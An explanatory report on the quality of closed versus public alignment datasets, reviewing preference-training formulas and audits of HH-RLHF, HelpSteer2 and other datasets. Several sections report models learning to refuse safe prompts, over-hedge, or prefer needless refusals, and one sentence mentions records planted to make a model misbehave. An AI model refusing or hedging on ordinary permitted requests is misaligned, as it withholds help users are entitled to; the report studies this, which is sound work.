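# Are Closed Alignment Datasets Better Than Public Ones, and How Could Developers Check?

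## What alignment datasets are and what "quality" means

An alignment dataset is a set of examples that developers use to shape how a language model behaves after pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. After pre-training alone, a model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers use alignment data to train it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. They mostly keep this data private. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) note in *When Data is the Algorithm* that most leading models come without any disclosure of the human or machine preferences behind them. Researchers elsewhere work with public datasets, and people often assume that the private ones are cleaner. Whether they are depends partly on the meaning of "cleaner", which people use in several senses.

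### Instruction data and preference data

Instruction data consists of prompts paired with answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. For example, a record might pair the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the Moon changes shape" with a few sentences by a teacher about sunlight falling on one half of the Moon.

Preference data adds a comparison between responses. According to Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, each record needs at least a prompt, two responses and a label marking the preferred one. For the Moon prompt, answer A might explain that the Sun always lights half of the Moon and that we see more or less of that half as the Moon orbits us. Answer B might make the common mistake of attributing the phases to the Earth's shadow. An annotator, who may be a person or another model, marks A as better, which means only that it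 is better than B. Nathan Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that every answer in a comparison may be wrong and that a model can still learn from a well-labelled pair.

Developers use such pairs in two main ways. One is to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which turns comparisons into scores:

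P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives A an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make −log P as small as possible across the dataset, where P is the probability the reward model gives to the labeled choice. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write answers that score highly. People worry about wrong labels because each pair changes the score gap in proportion to 1 − P. If the reward model already puts A two points ahead, a correct label widens the gap in proportion to 0.12, while a wrong one narrows it in proportion to 0.88.

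The other way is direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs themselves. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, set out the quantity that replaces the score gap:

m = β [ log(p(A)/q(A)) − log(p(B)/q(B)) ]

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, q is the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it, and β sets how strongly training ties the model to that copy. Minimising −log σ(m) makes A more likely, relative to B, than it was in the reference copy. Neither method checks whether the label was right.

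Developers now also buy scoring rubrics and automatic checkers. A rubric lists the criteria for judging answers to one prompt. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* reproduces one for a prompt about a museum exhibit, with five hard rules (exactly five artifacts, for instance) and five looser principles about style and clarity. A checker is a program that tests an answer directly, for example by running its code or comparing its final number with the correct one. Lambert's 2026 *Lecture 8* describes a data industry that has become more complex than preference labelling and now also sells "environments", which are practice tasks for models. A faulty criterion or checker can misgrade every answer it is used to judge.

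### Closed, public and in between

A dataset is public if anyone can download and read its records, and closed if outsiders cannot inspect them. A dataset can be closed even when the model trained on it is open. Meta, for example, released the weights of Llama 3.1 (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a detailed report on its training, but not the preference data, as Lambert observed in his newsletter, Interconnects. This is the usual situation for open models. As of 2026, Lambert knows of none whose makers have released all of its human preference data together with the methods they used to collect it.

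Whether a dataset is public or closed is separate from who labelled it. Data vendors, which recruit annotators and sell their work to AI developers, supply both kinds. Nvidia's public HelpSteer datasets drew on human preference data from the vendor Scale AI, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, commissioned its public instruction dataset No Robots in the same way as large laboratories commission theirs. UltraFeedback, another widely used public dataset, has labels from GPT-4. Public and closed datasets can therefore both contain professional work, although people often discuss the comparison as one between volunteers and professionals.

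### Six senses of quality

Shen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that little was known about when one preference dataset is better than another, or even "what 'better' can mean". At least six meanings are in use.

The most obvious sense of quality is that the labels are correct. A label is an error if it is wrong by the dataset's own instructions. If the instructions put accuracy first and a hurried annotator picks the Earth's-shadow answer, that label is an error rather than a matter of taste. Finding such errors requires the instructions and a reader who knows the subject, and often there is no more reliable standard to check against. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, states that no ground truth exists for the correctness of such data, so it scores each method by evaluating models trained on the cleaned data.

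Labels also vary in consistency, which is usually measured by the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. But disagreement may reflect taste or unclear instructions. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined items in Anthropic's public HH-RLHF preference dataset on which annotators disagreed, and attributed only 2% of the disagreement to mislabelling and 94% to subjective questions, differing criteria and differing thresholds. Labels also depend on how annotators are asked. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that scoring each answer in a pair and choosing directly between them gave conflicting results in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI annotators.

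High agreement doesn't establish that labels are correct either. A model that always prefers the longer answer will produce perfectly consistent labels, even when the longer answer is worse. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias.

Quality also depends on the prompts and answers themselves, because a correct label on a worthless pair teaches a model little. Yeh and colleagues found prompts that asked the assistant to guess the user's eye colour. They also found pairs in which both answers gave harmful advice, but the annotator had to pick one because there was no "both are bad" option. The quality of the answers may matter more than the choice between them. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that results under DPO depend mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and less on that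 of the rejected ones, which implies that a dataset with flawless labels but mediocre answers is not a good one.

Coverage is the range of tasks, languages and people that the data represents. Djuhera and colleagues sorted public datasets by task and found that requests for information made up about half of HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each made up 2–6%. Freedom from tampering means nobody has planted records to make the model misbehave. It is listed separately because a planted record can look ordinary and have a defensible label, so a search for mistakes may miss it.

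The last sense of quality is how well the data fits the model being trained, and it most challenges the idea of a single ranking. For two small models, Zhang and colleagues estimated how far a training step on each of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback would move the model in the direction favoured by a separate validation set. They then trained on the lowest, middle and highest thirds separately. The lowest third made the models worse at telling good answers from bad, the highest led to overfitting, and the middle third helped steadily. The estimates depend on the model, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair that benefits one model may harm another. These models had roughly a billion parameters or fewer, far fewer than a commercial assistant, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But practitioners report similar problems. Lambert's former team at Hugging Face tried to reuse one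 model's preference data for another, on a small paid contract, and failed. Many developers therefore favour on-policy data, meaning preference data collected on answers from the model in training or a close relative.

A dataset can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. Djuhera and colleagues trained the same starting models on five public preference datasets with identical settings. They also checked the labels with an independent reward model, which agreed with only 70–80% of them in four of the datasets. The exception was Code-Preference-Pairs, which consists entirely of programming tasks and showed fewer such conflicts, perhaps because broken code is easy to spot. A reward model is no oracle, but by this test its labels were the cleanest of the five. These are some of the results for one starting model, Llama-3.1-8B, beside those for TuluDPO, a general-purpose set:

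| Benchmark | Before preference training | After TuluDPO | After Code-Preference-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 57.9 | 67.2 | 70.7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.1 | 22.7 | 15.1 |
| Following exact instructions (IF-Eval) | 72.5 | 80.4 | 69.9 |
| Science questions (ARC-C) | 55.0 | 57.9 | 45.1 |

Code-Preference-Pairs ranked first of the five datasets on code but last on the average of all 14 benchmarks. With the other starting model, Qwen-2.5-7B, it did not do the same damage to science or instruction-following scores, though it still trailed TuluDPO on both. Clean labels therefore did not make up for narrow coverage, and how much the narrow coverage hurt performance depended on the starting model.

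### Three versions of the claim

"Closed data is better" can mean that the average closed dataset beats the average public one. This version is the hardest to test because nobody outside the companies has a list of closed datasets to sample from. It is also not very interesting, because the public datasets include abandoned experiments that no serious developer would use, and the closed ones presumably do too.

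The claim that closed datasets are better can mean that the best closed data beats the best public data. This is probably what most people have in mind. It compares whatever a leading laboratory used for its current assistant with something like TuluDPO or the latest HelpSteer. Even then, the answer could depend on which sense of quality is meant. For example, the closed set might cover difficult mathematics better but have a similar rate of label errors.

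The claim can also mean that a developer's own data is better for the developer's own model. This is much easier to believe, because only the developer can collect comparisons of an unreleased model's answers. The advantage comes from annotators having compared that model's own answers, so it would remain even if the developer published every record. This version of the claim can be true even if closed data has just as many labelling errors as public data.

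### Reasons to expect either answer

One argument for closed data is that companies can spend more on it. Just after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Interconnects' *Closed-API vs Open-source continues* put the price of a dataset for one specific task at roughly $100,000 to $1 million, and said that companies paying so much were unlikely to share. By 2024 Lambert thought it likely, based partly on rumour, that Meta had spent $10–20 million or more on preference data for one model. As of 2026 he puts the price of a single human preference label at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a model is less than a cent. Public projects rely on the model labels. Companies with large budgets can also hire annotators who can judge advanced mathematics or code, work that buyers have to book weeks ahead.

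Developers can also collect data in repeated rounds, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, which went through six rounds of preference collection and training. Between rounds, a team can check whether the data is helping, rewrite the instructions and discard data that failed. Lambert expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches in a typical contract. In 2024 he judged that researchers outside industry had largely not reproduced this process. A buyer who can recognise and discard bad batches should end up with fewer bad records than one who publishes everything.

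Lambert also writes that frontier laboratories "still treat human preference data as a competitive moat", meaning an advantage that rivals cannot easily copy. Because the laboratories can see the data, this is some evidence that it is valuable. But a dataset with an ordinary rate of label errors may still be valuable because it was expensive, covers rare skills or fits one model. In the same passage, Lambert mentions academic work in which preference data from models performs comparably. Some data also stays closed because vendors' default contract terms often forbid its release.

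However, paid collection has deadlines. Batches arrive weekly, and Lambert describes inexperienced teams that are still gathering comparisons on models they have no confidence in during the last weeks of a contract. Some vendors have failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Spending more may even make labels less accurate if the money goes toward harder questions, which annotators are more likely to get wrong.

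Closed data also has no outside readers. Developers normally keep the labelling instructions private, so even an outsider who obtained the records could not tell which labels broke the rules. Lambert describes an "unaudited gap" that runs from the instructions through the data to the model's behaviour. Developers do read their own data and have strong commercial reasons to care about it, but its quality depends heavily on how well their internal checking replaces outside review. Outsiders publish the mistakes they find in public data, while mistakes in closed data become known only if the developer reports them. Public datasets would therefore have more known faults even if the two kinds were equally bad.

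## What audits of public datasets found

Much of what outsiders know about errors in preference data comes from one dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Anthropic collected it for its own work on a helpful and harmless assistant and released it in 2022. Its errors are therefore evidence about the data AI labs collected early on for their own use, as well as about public data.

### How Anthropic collected HH-RLHF

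Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues believe their paper, *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), is the first outside audit of a preference dataset. Anthropic built the dataset by giving crowdworkers two kinds of task. In one, workers asked a model for help or advice and picked the more helpful of two responses, considering quality, comprehensiveness and factual accuracy. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more *harmful* of two responses, considering nothing else. For this second task, the dataset records the less harmful response as "chosen".

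Anthropic merged the results into a single dataset, now split into 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. About 73% of it comes from the helpfulness task. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined, hoping to get more varied conversations, and workers interpreted the word very differently. Some asked about violent crime, while one asked what the assistant would write with alphabet soup. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the red-teaming prompts into ten topics, including one they labelled "irrelevant" that contains a question about whether time flows only forward.

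These instructions affect how to read every audit of the data. If both answers to a red-teaming prompt help a burglar, a worker who follows the instructions correctly still marks one answer as the preferred "harmless" one.

### Reading the "harmless" answers

Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 of these conversations to develop categories, then used them to classify a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 preferred "harmless" answers. They found only 11.8% of the sample acceptable, meaning that the assistant declined for safety reasons or usefully explained why the subject was harmful. Another 44.5% were unhelpful, and were harmless only because the model had failed, for instance by printing a string of symbols or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and workers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse.

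These are bad numbers for a dataset that people use to teach harmlessness. But most of the labels could be correct under Anthropic's instructions, so the numbers are not a label error rate. The problem is mainly in the responses. An early model often produced two bad ones, and the worker had to pick between them. Better models should produce fewer such pairs, in both public and closed datasets, so the audit's results partly reflect the dataset's age.

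The authors read the conversations themselves and gave each one a single label, and they acknowledge that several readers would have been better. Another reader might well draw the line between "acceptable" and "unhelpful" differently, but that probably wouldn't turn 11.8% into a majority.

To test what models learn from the data, they also took three small, older models without extensive safety training and trained each on three versions of the dataset: the helpful part alone, the whole dataset, and the dataset without any prompt that mentions one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". They then tested the models on XSTest, which contains unsafe prompts and safe ones that look unsafe because of a word they contain. The table gives the percentage of safe prompts each model refused, followed by the percentage of unsafe ones.

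| Model | Helpful part only | Whole dataset | Identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 / 0.1 | 33.7 / 61.2 | 23.2 / 49.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 / 1.4 | 16.0 / 44.2 | 17.2 / 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 / 1.0 | 26.0 / 62.5 | 21.4 / 59.3 |

So the models did learn to refuse from the red-teaming data, despite its flaws. They also learned to refuse many safe requests and, apparently, to repeat the failures of the preferred answers. The word "sorry" appeared in 0.1% of GPT-2 large's outputs after training on the helpful part of the dataset and in 20% after training on the whole dataset, often in replies claiming not to understand the question. The test detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the refusals in the table may actually be replies of this kind.

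The models also refused prompts about some groups more often than others. Chehbouni and colleagues took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and inserted each identity term in turn. GPT-2 large refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans but 20% of those with the word "older". Terms such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-teaming part of the dataset, and "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful part, so the models may have learned to associate some groups with harm. Removing the identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models. It also reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three, so some of the improvement may come from the models refusing less in general.

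### Second opinions on the labels

Checking whether the labels are right requires someone to judge the pairs again. Yeh and colleagues asked three members of their laboratory to relabel 160 pairs from HH-RLHF, 80 from each part. They could prefer one answer or choose "both are good" or "both are bad". The majority preferred the answer the dataset marked as rejected in 25% of pairs and called both answers bad in another 25%. All three gave different labels in fewer than 5% of pairs.

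With 160 pairs, chance alone could move the 25% by about seven percentage points either way. The three also did not agree especially well. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.46, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Like Anthropic's workers, they decided for themselves what "better" meant, so a reversed verdict could be a correction or just another opinion.

Yeh and colleagues then reviewed the problem cases and their annotators' notes, and traced the problems to six sources. The percentages below cover pairs on which the three annotators tended to disagree and pairs in which they agreed that both responses were bad.

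| Source of unreliability | Example | Share of low-agreement pairs | Share of "both are bad" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling | A user asks for date ideas other than board games, and the chosen answer talks about board games | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question, little context | For a trip to San Diego, one answer suggests Legoland and the other shopping and craft beer | 28% | 0% |
| Different criteria | Asked for software that reads books aloud, one answer asks about budget and the other names products | 29% | 25% |
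| Different thresholds | Neither answer is much help to someone trying to meet people in a new city, but one is arguably a little better | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful advice in both answers | Both answers discuss the best time to burgle a neighbour | 0% | 39% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | Neither answer understands a joke about the number seven | 4% | 36% |

The 2% figure for mislabelling covers only pairs on which careful readers disagreed, whereas they would agree about a blatant mistake. Blatant mistakes should mostly be among the 25% of pairs where the majority preferred the rejected answer, and Yeh and colleagues give no breakdown for that group. The true rate of label errors in their sample could therefore be much higher than 2%, though it is probably lower than 25%, since some of those preferences must be matters of taste.

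The problems in the two columns also need different remedies. Clearer instructions might help with differing criteria and thresholds, but they would not help with a pair in which both answers assist a burglar. In that case, the annotator needs a way to reject both answers, or the developer needs better ones.

*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) contains a more alarming figure from a smaller check. The team used GPT-4o to pick out mathematics questions in HH-RLHF and drew 50 examples from them. Annotators found that over 40% of the preferred answers were incorrect. The team presents this as a sign of severe quality problems in popular preference datasets, but mathematics questions are a small part of HH-RLHF, and early assistants were notably bad at them. With 50 examples, the figure could also easily be off by 14 points.

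Góral and colleagues counted a preferred answer as incorrect if it was inaccurate, whether or not the alternative was any better, so an incorrect preferred answer isn't necessarily a label error. In one of their examples, the user asked for the square root of 9 and the worker preferred 3.16 to 3, so the label is wrong. In another, the user wanted to solve 23z + 3 = 10. The preferred answer gave z = 0.7 and the rejected one gave about 2.6, while the correct value is 7/23, or about 0.3. Both answers are wrong, but the label is defensible because the preferred one is closer.

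### Searching for errors with models

Reading pairs by hand is slow, and the largest recent audit of HH-RLHF relies on models instead. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, looked for labels that clash with the labels on similar prompts. For each pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They showed a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, the original conversation and its two answers, and recorded the probability the model gave to the human's choice. Then they repeated this with one of the similar pairs, including its label, shown first as an example. The quantity of interest is the change:

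Δ = log P(human's choice | example, pair) − log P(human's choice | pair)

They averaged Δ over the 15 examples and compared that average with those of the neighbouring pairs. Unusually low or high averages are suspicious. A very low average means the model rated the label plausible until it was given people's labels for similar cases. A very high one usually means the model rated the label implausible without the examples, and only somewhat less so with them.

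In the test split, this method flagged 450 of the 8,552 pairs. The researchers then showed a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, each flagged pair beside the neighbour that most contradicted it, and asked whether either label was objectively wrong. They told Gemini to leave alone toss-ups and pairs in which both answers were poor. Gemini confirmed 191 errors.

In one of the confirmed errors, a user who has been drinking asks whether he can drive. One answer suggests he try driving to see how it goes, while the other advises against driving if he feels drunk and offers to call an Uber. The human label marks the first answer as better. In the red-teaming part of the dataset, a worker who absent-mindedly clicked on the better answer would have produced this kind of reversal.

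Of the flagged pairs, 31.5% were wrong. Dividing 191 by 450 gives a higher figure, 42%, because some of the 191 are neighbours included only for comparison. Applying even the 31.5% figure to the whole dataset would overestimate its error rate, because the method flagged pairs that looked suspicious.

Randomly chosen pairs give a better estimate of the overall error rate. Gemini judged 18.4% of them faulty in the test split and 14.9% of 1,490 in the training split. If the second rate held throughout the training split, about 24,000 of its labels would be wrong. The full search of that split examined 8,500 flagged pairs and found 3,873 faulty records, so it would have missed most of the errors. The search method is meant to find errors efficiently, but its count is a poor guide to how many remain.

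These rates also depend on the judge. Song and colleagues gave the flagged test pairs to two other models, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three judges confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. An auditor could therefore report 191, 118 or 38 errors from the same search.

The researchers attribute the gap mainly to strictness. Gemini found a contradiction in 38.4% of comparisons, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. But strictness can't be the whole explanation. If the judges ranked the pairs alike and only used different thresholds, Gemini and Claude would disagree on about 13% of comparisons, and the other combinations on fewer. Instead, any two judges disagreed on 32–40%. All three agreed on 48%, compared with about a third if they had answered independently at those rates, so they were evidently picking up something in common, though they often disagreed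 about which labels were wrong.

The judges' rules also differed from Anthropic's. The researchers prompted Gemini to favor accurate, helpful and clear answers and to rank harmlessness above helpfulness, whereas Anthropic told workers on the red-teaming task to ignore helpfulness. One category of confirmed error in the training split is "unhelpful evasion", in which a worker preferred a needless refusal or clarifying question to a direct answer. If the pair came from the red-teaming part, the worker may have been following instructions. Some of the "errors" may therefore be wrong only by a standard the researchers introduced later.

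Other evidence supports at least the clearer cases. Three models that had not acted as judges disagreed with about 37% of the human labels in the test split, but with 73–83% of the errors that Gemini confirmed and 87–95% of those that all three judges confirmed. This evidence is weaker than those figures suggest, because the search tends to flag labels that differ from models' predictions. The same models also disagreed with 53–61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared. Song and colleagues acknowledge that models may agree partly because they share assumptions.

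They also trained Qwen3.5-9B on the training split to see which labels it could learn. Near the end of training, it ranked the answers as the human had in 71% of a clean sample but only 41% of the confirmed errors. This is good evidence that those labels conflict with the rest of the dataset, though a sincere minority opinion would conflict with it too. Correcting or removing the confirmed errors and retraining raised accuracy on the full test split by only about half a percentage point, perhaps because the corrections affected fewer than 3% of the pairs.

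### Other public datasets

Song and colleagues applied a version of their method to HelpSteer2, in which annotators rate single answers from 0 to 4. Because it is vendor data, HelpSteer2 is closer than HH-RLHF to what laboratories buy today. The researchers started with the 8,433 answers rated 4 and flagged those that made the model worse at predicting other answers rated 4. They then searched the answers rated 0 or 1 for ones that resembled a flagged answer and responded to a similar prompt. This gave 70 pairs, and Gemini judged 18 of them to be real contradictions.

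In several cases, one annotator missed a fault that another caught. Two users asked for studies on apps for reporting road problems, and both received material that the researchers could not verify, but one answer scored 4 and the other 1. Another answer received full marks despite giving the wrong dates for 2024. Song and colleagues suggest that annotators miss errors in fluent, well-formatted answers, which is plausible, since a made-up citation looks fine until somebody searches for it. Paying for better annotators doesn't remove this problem unless they also have time to check the answers.

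The 18 in 70, or 25.7%, is even less representative of its dataset than the HH-RLHF figures are of theirs, because all 70 pairs already combined similar answers with opposite ratings. In a control sample of 70 such pairs whose top-rated answers the method had not flagged, Gemini confirmed only four contradictions. Gemini was also less consistent on HelpSteer2. When the researchers repeated some of the judgements, it gave the same verdict on 36 of 45 pairs, compared with 90 of 99 from HH-RLHF.

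Error rates are much lower for labels that mark a comment or conversation as safe or unsafe. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that an automated framework found and fixed errors in an average of 6.16% of labels across 11 datasets for training harmless models. The lower rate doesn't mean these datasets are three or four times as clean as HH-RLHF, because deciding whether one comment is unsafe is often easier than deciding which of two mediocre answers is better.

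In the larger version of *BeaverTails* (2023), a public safety dataset, an average of 3.34 crowdworkers labelled each of about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. They agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62.39% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 60.91% on which was more harmless. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement on either kind of question, so agreement on the comparisons was only moderately better than chance.

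Yeh and colleagues' second group of readers reversed a quarter of the labels, but this may be only ordinary disagreement if two crowdworkers routinely disagree on more than a third of comparisons in another dataset. The setups differ, and Yeh and colleagues' readers had extra options. Still, an auditor who wants to call reversals errors needs to show that they happen more often than two people normally disagree.

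### Why the rates cannot be averaged

These audits reported faults in about 6% to 88% of the items they examined, depending on the audit. Each audit counted different things, so an average of these rates would not describe any dataset.

| Audit | Items examined | Judge | What counted as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chehbouni and colleagues | About 4,200 random "harmless" answers | One author per item | Preferred answer harmful or unhelpful | 88.2% |
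| Góral and colleagues | 50 mathematics questions | Three annotators | Preferred answer incorrect | Over 40% |
| Yeh and colleagues | 160 random pairs | Majority of three lab members | Rejected answer better | 25% |
| Song and colleagues | Random pairs from the HH-RLHF test split | One AI model | Label objectively wrong | 18.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 11 datasets of comments and conversations | Automated framework | Wrong safety label | 6.16% on average |

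Whether the burglary pair counts as a fault depends on each audit's definition. Its preferred answer would count as harmful under Chehbouni and colleagues' categories, so the pair would add to their 88.2%. It would not add to Yeh and colleagues' 25%, because it belongs under "both are bad". Song and colleagues told their judge to leave such pairs alone, and Góral and colleagues would not have seen it, because it isn't about mathematics.

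Even the two audits that seem most comparable, at 25% and 18.4%, differ in their sampling and criteria as well as their judges. Yeh and colleagues drew equally from the two parts of HH-RLHF, although the helpful part is nearly three times as large. If errors are more common in one part, equal sampling alone would shift the result. Their readers could also reverse a label whenever they preferred the other answer, while Gemini had to find the label objectively wrong.

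For the same reason, none of these figures can serve as a benchmark for closed data. Suppose a developer reported a 5% error rate for its private preference data, compared with the 25% for HH-RLHF. The developer might have counted only labels that broke its written rules, while Yeh and colleagues counted every pair in which they preferred the other answer. HH-RLHF's error rate might also be much lower under the developer's definition.

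## What developers have reported about their own data

Developers know their own labelling instructions, so they could count the label errors in their private data in a way outsiders can't. They have mostly published agreement rates between annotators, a few searches for mistakes, and general descriptions of how they clean their data, all of which are weaker evidence than an error count.

### Agreement rates

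The best-known agreement rates come from OpenAI and Anthropic papers of 2020 to 2022. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The team did many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions. They then trained annotators on a shared set of examples, kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough, and later dismissed the weakest performers.

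*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used similar methods for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and most prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

When Anthropic collected HH-RLHF, it spot-checked crowdworkers' writing but did not filter them on the quality of their labels, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The company guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. It hoped that a varied dataset would give about as good a return on its cost as a smaller one with more checking.

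| Paper | Who labelled the same items | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | An annotator and a researcher | Choosing between two summaries by the same model | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | Choosing between two summaries by the same model | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two annotators | Choosing between summaries in the training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two annotators who had passed a screening test | Ranking answers to varied prompts | 72.6% |
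| Ouyang and colleagues | Two annotators who had taken no screening test | Ranking answers to varied prompts | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | A crowdworker and a researcher | Choosing the more helpful or more harmful reply | About 63% |

Anthropic's figure is the lowest, and Bai and colleagues call it poor. It is based on roughly 320 pairs, which they suspect were unrepresentative because their reward model did several percentage points worse on them than on the full test set. With a sample that small, chance alone could move the figure by about five points.

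These agreement rates give little support to the idea that private data is more consistent. OpenAI released its roughly 65,000 summary comparisons and Anthropic released HH-RLHF, so only the InstructGPT comparisons are closed. Annotators agreed about as often in OpenAI's closed dataset (72.6%) as in its public one (72%). However, the InstructGPT prompts covered many more kinds of task, which may have made agreement harder.

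Agreement also depends heavily on which pairs annotators see. In the summary project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. A developer could therefore raise its agreement rate by choosing pairs in which one answer is obviously worse. The rate could also fall as the developer's models improve and their answers become harder to tell apart.

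In both OpenAI projects, most comparisons had only one annotator, because the money for a second opinion could buy another comparison instead. Most records therefore don't show whether a second annotator would have reversed the label.

### From agreement to errors

It is tempting to convert these rates into error rates. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that two annotators each choose the wrong one with probability e, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

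agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives:

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

HH-RLHF's 63% agreement rate corresponds to an estimated label error rate of about 25%, and InstructGPT's 73% rate corresponds to about 16%.

The formula assumes that both annotators are equally accurate, which is doubtful when one is a researcher and the other a crowdworker. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, 63% agreement would mean that the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time.

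The assumption of independence matters even more. Annotators with the same weakness make the same mistakes, and those mistakes count as agreement. If two people disagree on 27% of pairs and every pair has a right answer, one of them must be wrong on each of those pairs, so their average error rate is at least 13.5%. Every 1% of pairs that both get wrong adds a percentage point. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2.6% of pairs, which gives the formula's 16%. But the agreement rate could be the same if both were wrong on 10% of pairs, or 30%.

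Developers have described weaknesses in their own data. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing broken web links, which they could have discovered by clicking. An earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), used labels from Scale AI to train models whose summaries the annotators liked. Stiennon and colleagues report that the researchers thought those summaries were fairly poor. The annotators had tended to prefer text copied from the original.

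Instructions can push every annotator in the same direction too. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much, even when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin. They suspected that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility. A label that favours the hedging answer may then follow the dataset's instructions correctly and still train the model to hedge too much. OpenAI also told annotators to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished model, so a label that was correct for one purpose could be wrong for the other.

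Differences in taste distort the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose people split evenly on 54% of pairs, such as whether Legoland or craft beer is the better suggestion for San Diego, and all agree on the rest. Two annotators would agree on the 46% of pairs with a clear answer and on another 27% by chance, for a total of 73%. The formula would again give an error rate of 16%, even though nobody had made a mistake.

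In the summary project, researchers agreed about 95% of the time when they discussed comparisons with one another, and 65–80% of the time otherwise. Much of their disagreement therefore probably didn't come from fixed differences in taste, although people also give way in discussions without being persuaded.

In the other result, taking the majority view of three annotators raised their agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If people had split evenly on the contested pairs, voting would not have helped. If each person departed independently from a common view on about 17% of pairs, as the formula implies, voting should have raised agreement to about 78%, which is close to what happened. So there probably was a common view, though voting cannot establish that it was correct.

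Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 61.65% of comparisons when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed on 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. By the formula, the error rate would fall from 26% to 19% for helpfulness and 21% for safety, but the main change was that annotators no longer had to weigh one quality against the other.

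A developer may also have good reasons to keep doubtful labels. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their data generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than the others but still worth including, and excluding the workers with the poorest agreement did not help. Commercial pressure to train a better model therefore doesn't always lead developers to remove errors.

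### Errors in ChatGPT's training data

OpenAI came closer to measuring errors directly when it trained a model called CriticGPT to write comments on the faults in an answer (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to produce critiques that would earn high ratings.

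The team ran this critic on a large subset of the ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, contractors indicated that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

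The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so it is not an error rate for ChatGPT's training data, or even for the "flawless" answers in it. McAleese and colleagues do not report what share of the "flawless" answers the critic flagged. If it flagged a tenth of them, the confirmed problems would affect 2.4% of those answers, and if it flagged half, 12%. Any problems that the critic missed would add to these figures.

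The gap between 6% and 24% could have several causes. The critic may have picked out answers that were worse than average, or it may have helped contractors notice faults they would have overlooked. Some critiques may also have misled the contractors, since the critic sometimes reports bugs that don't exist.

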